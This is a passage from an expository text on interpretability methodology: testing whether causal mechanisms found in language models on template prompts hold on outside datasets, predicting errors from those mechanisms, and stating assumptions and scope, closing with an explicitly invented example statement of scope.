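Datasets can share incidental properties even if their builders never met. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the fisherman holding it. Anglers' photographs from a different website would also show many fingers. Two text datasets may derive from the same older benchmark, or the same language model may have written both and started every story with the main character.

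The two datasets may also share an answer format. The colour questions and ARC both offer four lettered options, so success on both is little evidence about open-ended questions. The input format can also matter. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text and that did not generalise when the same model processed web text.

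Lee and colleagues also describe an imaginary translation model. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is biased, but if it responds to men, it may not be. More data of the same kind would never show which it responds to, but a text about a female doctor would.

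An outside dataset can have its own shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. According to Lee and colleagues, popular datasets for this task let models find the right answer from just one of the sentences. A network that takes such a shortcut may bypass the mechanism under test, and the intervention will then fail for a reason specific to the dataset.

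The tester can look for shortcuts by removing the information that the task requires and checking whether accuracy stays above chance. If it does, the dataset contains a shortcut, but the network may not use it when given the full prompt. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on shortcuts found in one of them. It is therefore best to report the affected prompts separately.

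### Predicting errors from a mechanism

If a mechanism explains how a network reaches correct answers, it should also help predict when the network will go wrong. Huang and colleagues tested this, mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used DAS to locate causal variables on prompts the network answered correctly. For each new prompt, they copied the variable's value into runs on several of the earlier prompts and checked whether the altered outputs matched the causal model's predictions. The network's answer to the new prompt was more likely to be right when more of these outputs matched.

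In IOI, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the network answers a new prompt with the first name, copying the variable's value from that prompt into the earlier prompts should make the network choose the first name there too. If it doesn't, the network may have answered the new prompt in some other way.

Huang and colleagues tried ten changes to the prompts across five tasks, such as adding typing errors, rephrasing the template or giving prices in another currency. They scored the predictions by AUC-ROC, which Schiffman also used and which here measures how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones. Their method improved the average by 13.84 per cent over earlier baselines, which included the network's own confidence and classifiers trained on its activations. It scored highest on eight of the ten changes, but its lead varied.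 With a new currency, it scored 0.86, against 0.63 for the best baseline. With a distracting extra option in multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.81, against 0.77.

Another experiment varied the size of the shift. The network had to name a city's country after seeing two examples. When both example cities were in Vietnam, accuracy was 89 per cent, and confidence predicted the errors as well as the mechanism did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.93 for each. When both were in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent. Confidence then scored at most 0.74, while the mechanism still scored 0.93.

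These results are good evidence that a subspace found on one set of prompts can remain informative on others. They are weaker evidence about outside datasets, because the new prompts are variants of the original ones. Huang and colleagues made the changes themselves, selected ones that lowered accuracy, and tried to leave the mechanism needed for the task unchanged.

They also found that a high IIA does not guarantee good predictions. Some representations in earlier layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not it answers correctly. Such a variable could transfer perfectly to outside data and still explain none of the network's errors there.

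### Objections to outside testing

A claim limited to its templates needs no outside test, and it can still be useful. Researchers can use the IOI circuit to compare interpretability methods, for example, whatever GPT-2 does with ordinary sentences. But the title or abstract should then state the limit, and a phrase like "how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects" goes beyond it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, and a limited claim falls well short of that.

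An outside dataset changes many things at once, so a failure on it doesn't show which change was responsible. To find out, the tester needs prompts that lie between the two datasets, with only some of those changes. If these are too much work to build, the failure still shows that the claim is too broad. Having many changes at once is much less of a problem when the mechanism succeeds, because it has usually passed a harder test than if only one thing had changed.

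The most serious worry is that natural text may not isolate the behaviour. In "The customer was thirsty, so the waiter gave a drink to", general knowledge about waiters is enough to identify the recipient. If an intervention on the network's record of names fails here, the causal model of how it tracks names may still be right. Editing the passage can often help. For example, the tester can turn the waiter and the customer into two friends and leave the rest unchanged. If the behaviour still disappears from every passage except the templates after such edits, outside text cannot test the mechanism any further, and the researchers should report that they have observed it only in templates.

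### Stating the assumptions and the scope

Readers can judge a result on outside data only if they know the assumptions behind it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers to state the conditions under which their evidence would support a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. A high score doesn't establish that any of these conditions holds.

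Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Two coders also found no such section in a set of 30 papers, but they saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. These could hardly reveal a section in the main text, so the second result adds little evidence.

Lin and Liu ask each paper to state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if they failed. They accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate. Hu and colleagues add that the choice of measurement is part of the evidence, since the results of activation patching can vary with the way researchers corrupt the input and with the metric. For a test on outside data, these recommendations suggest that researchers should report, besides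 the dataset audit and the baseline scores:

- where both datasets came from, including any ancestor, text generator or answer format they share;
- every property that is constant across both;
- what they froze, what they refitted, and what they changed after seeing results;
- how far the altered activations lay from natural ones.

For the revised model of the restaurant scenes, tested on a third dataset of letters, an invented statement of scope might read as follows:

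> This is a causal claim about Gemma-2-2b-it, based on interchange interventions. When a short passage gives two to four people one item each and a question asks who has a particular item, a subspace at the last token in layer 17 carries the item's position if it comes first or last, and a pointer to the person otherwise. The subspace was fitted on template prompts. Intervening on it without refitting produced the predicted name on 85 of 120 pairs of prompts, each pair from a different set of letters written for another purpose (71 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 62 to 78). Random subspaces of the same size succeeded on 8 per cent, a refitted subspace on 79 per cent and the purely positional model on 46 per cent. The claim does not cover another 51 pairs, which were excluded because the network answered at least one prompt wrongly. The claim also assumes that the interventions activate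 no pathway that is inactive on ordinary text. If that is false, the subspace can still change the answer, but its normal role is unknown. Eleven altered vectors lay unusually far from natural ones, and leaving them out changes the score to 72 per cent. The evidence is limited to this network and to English passages that list two to four people, give each exactly one item and put the question last.
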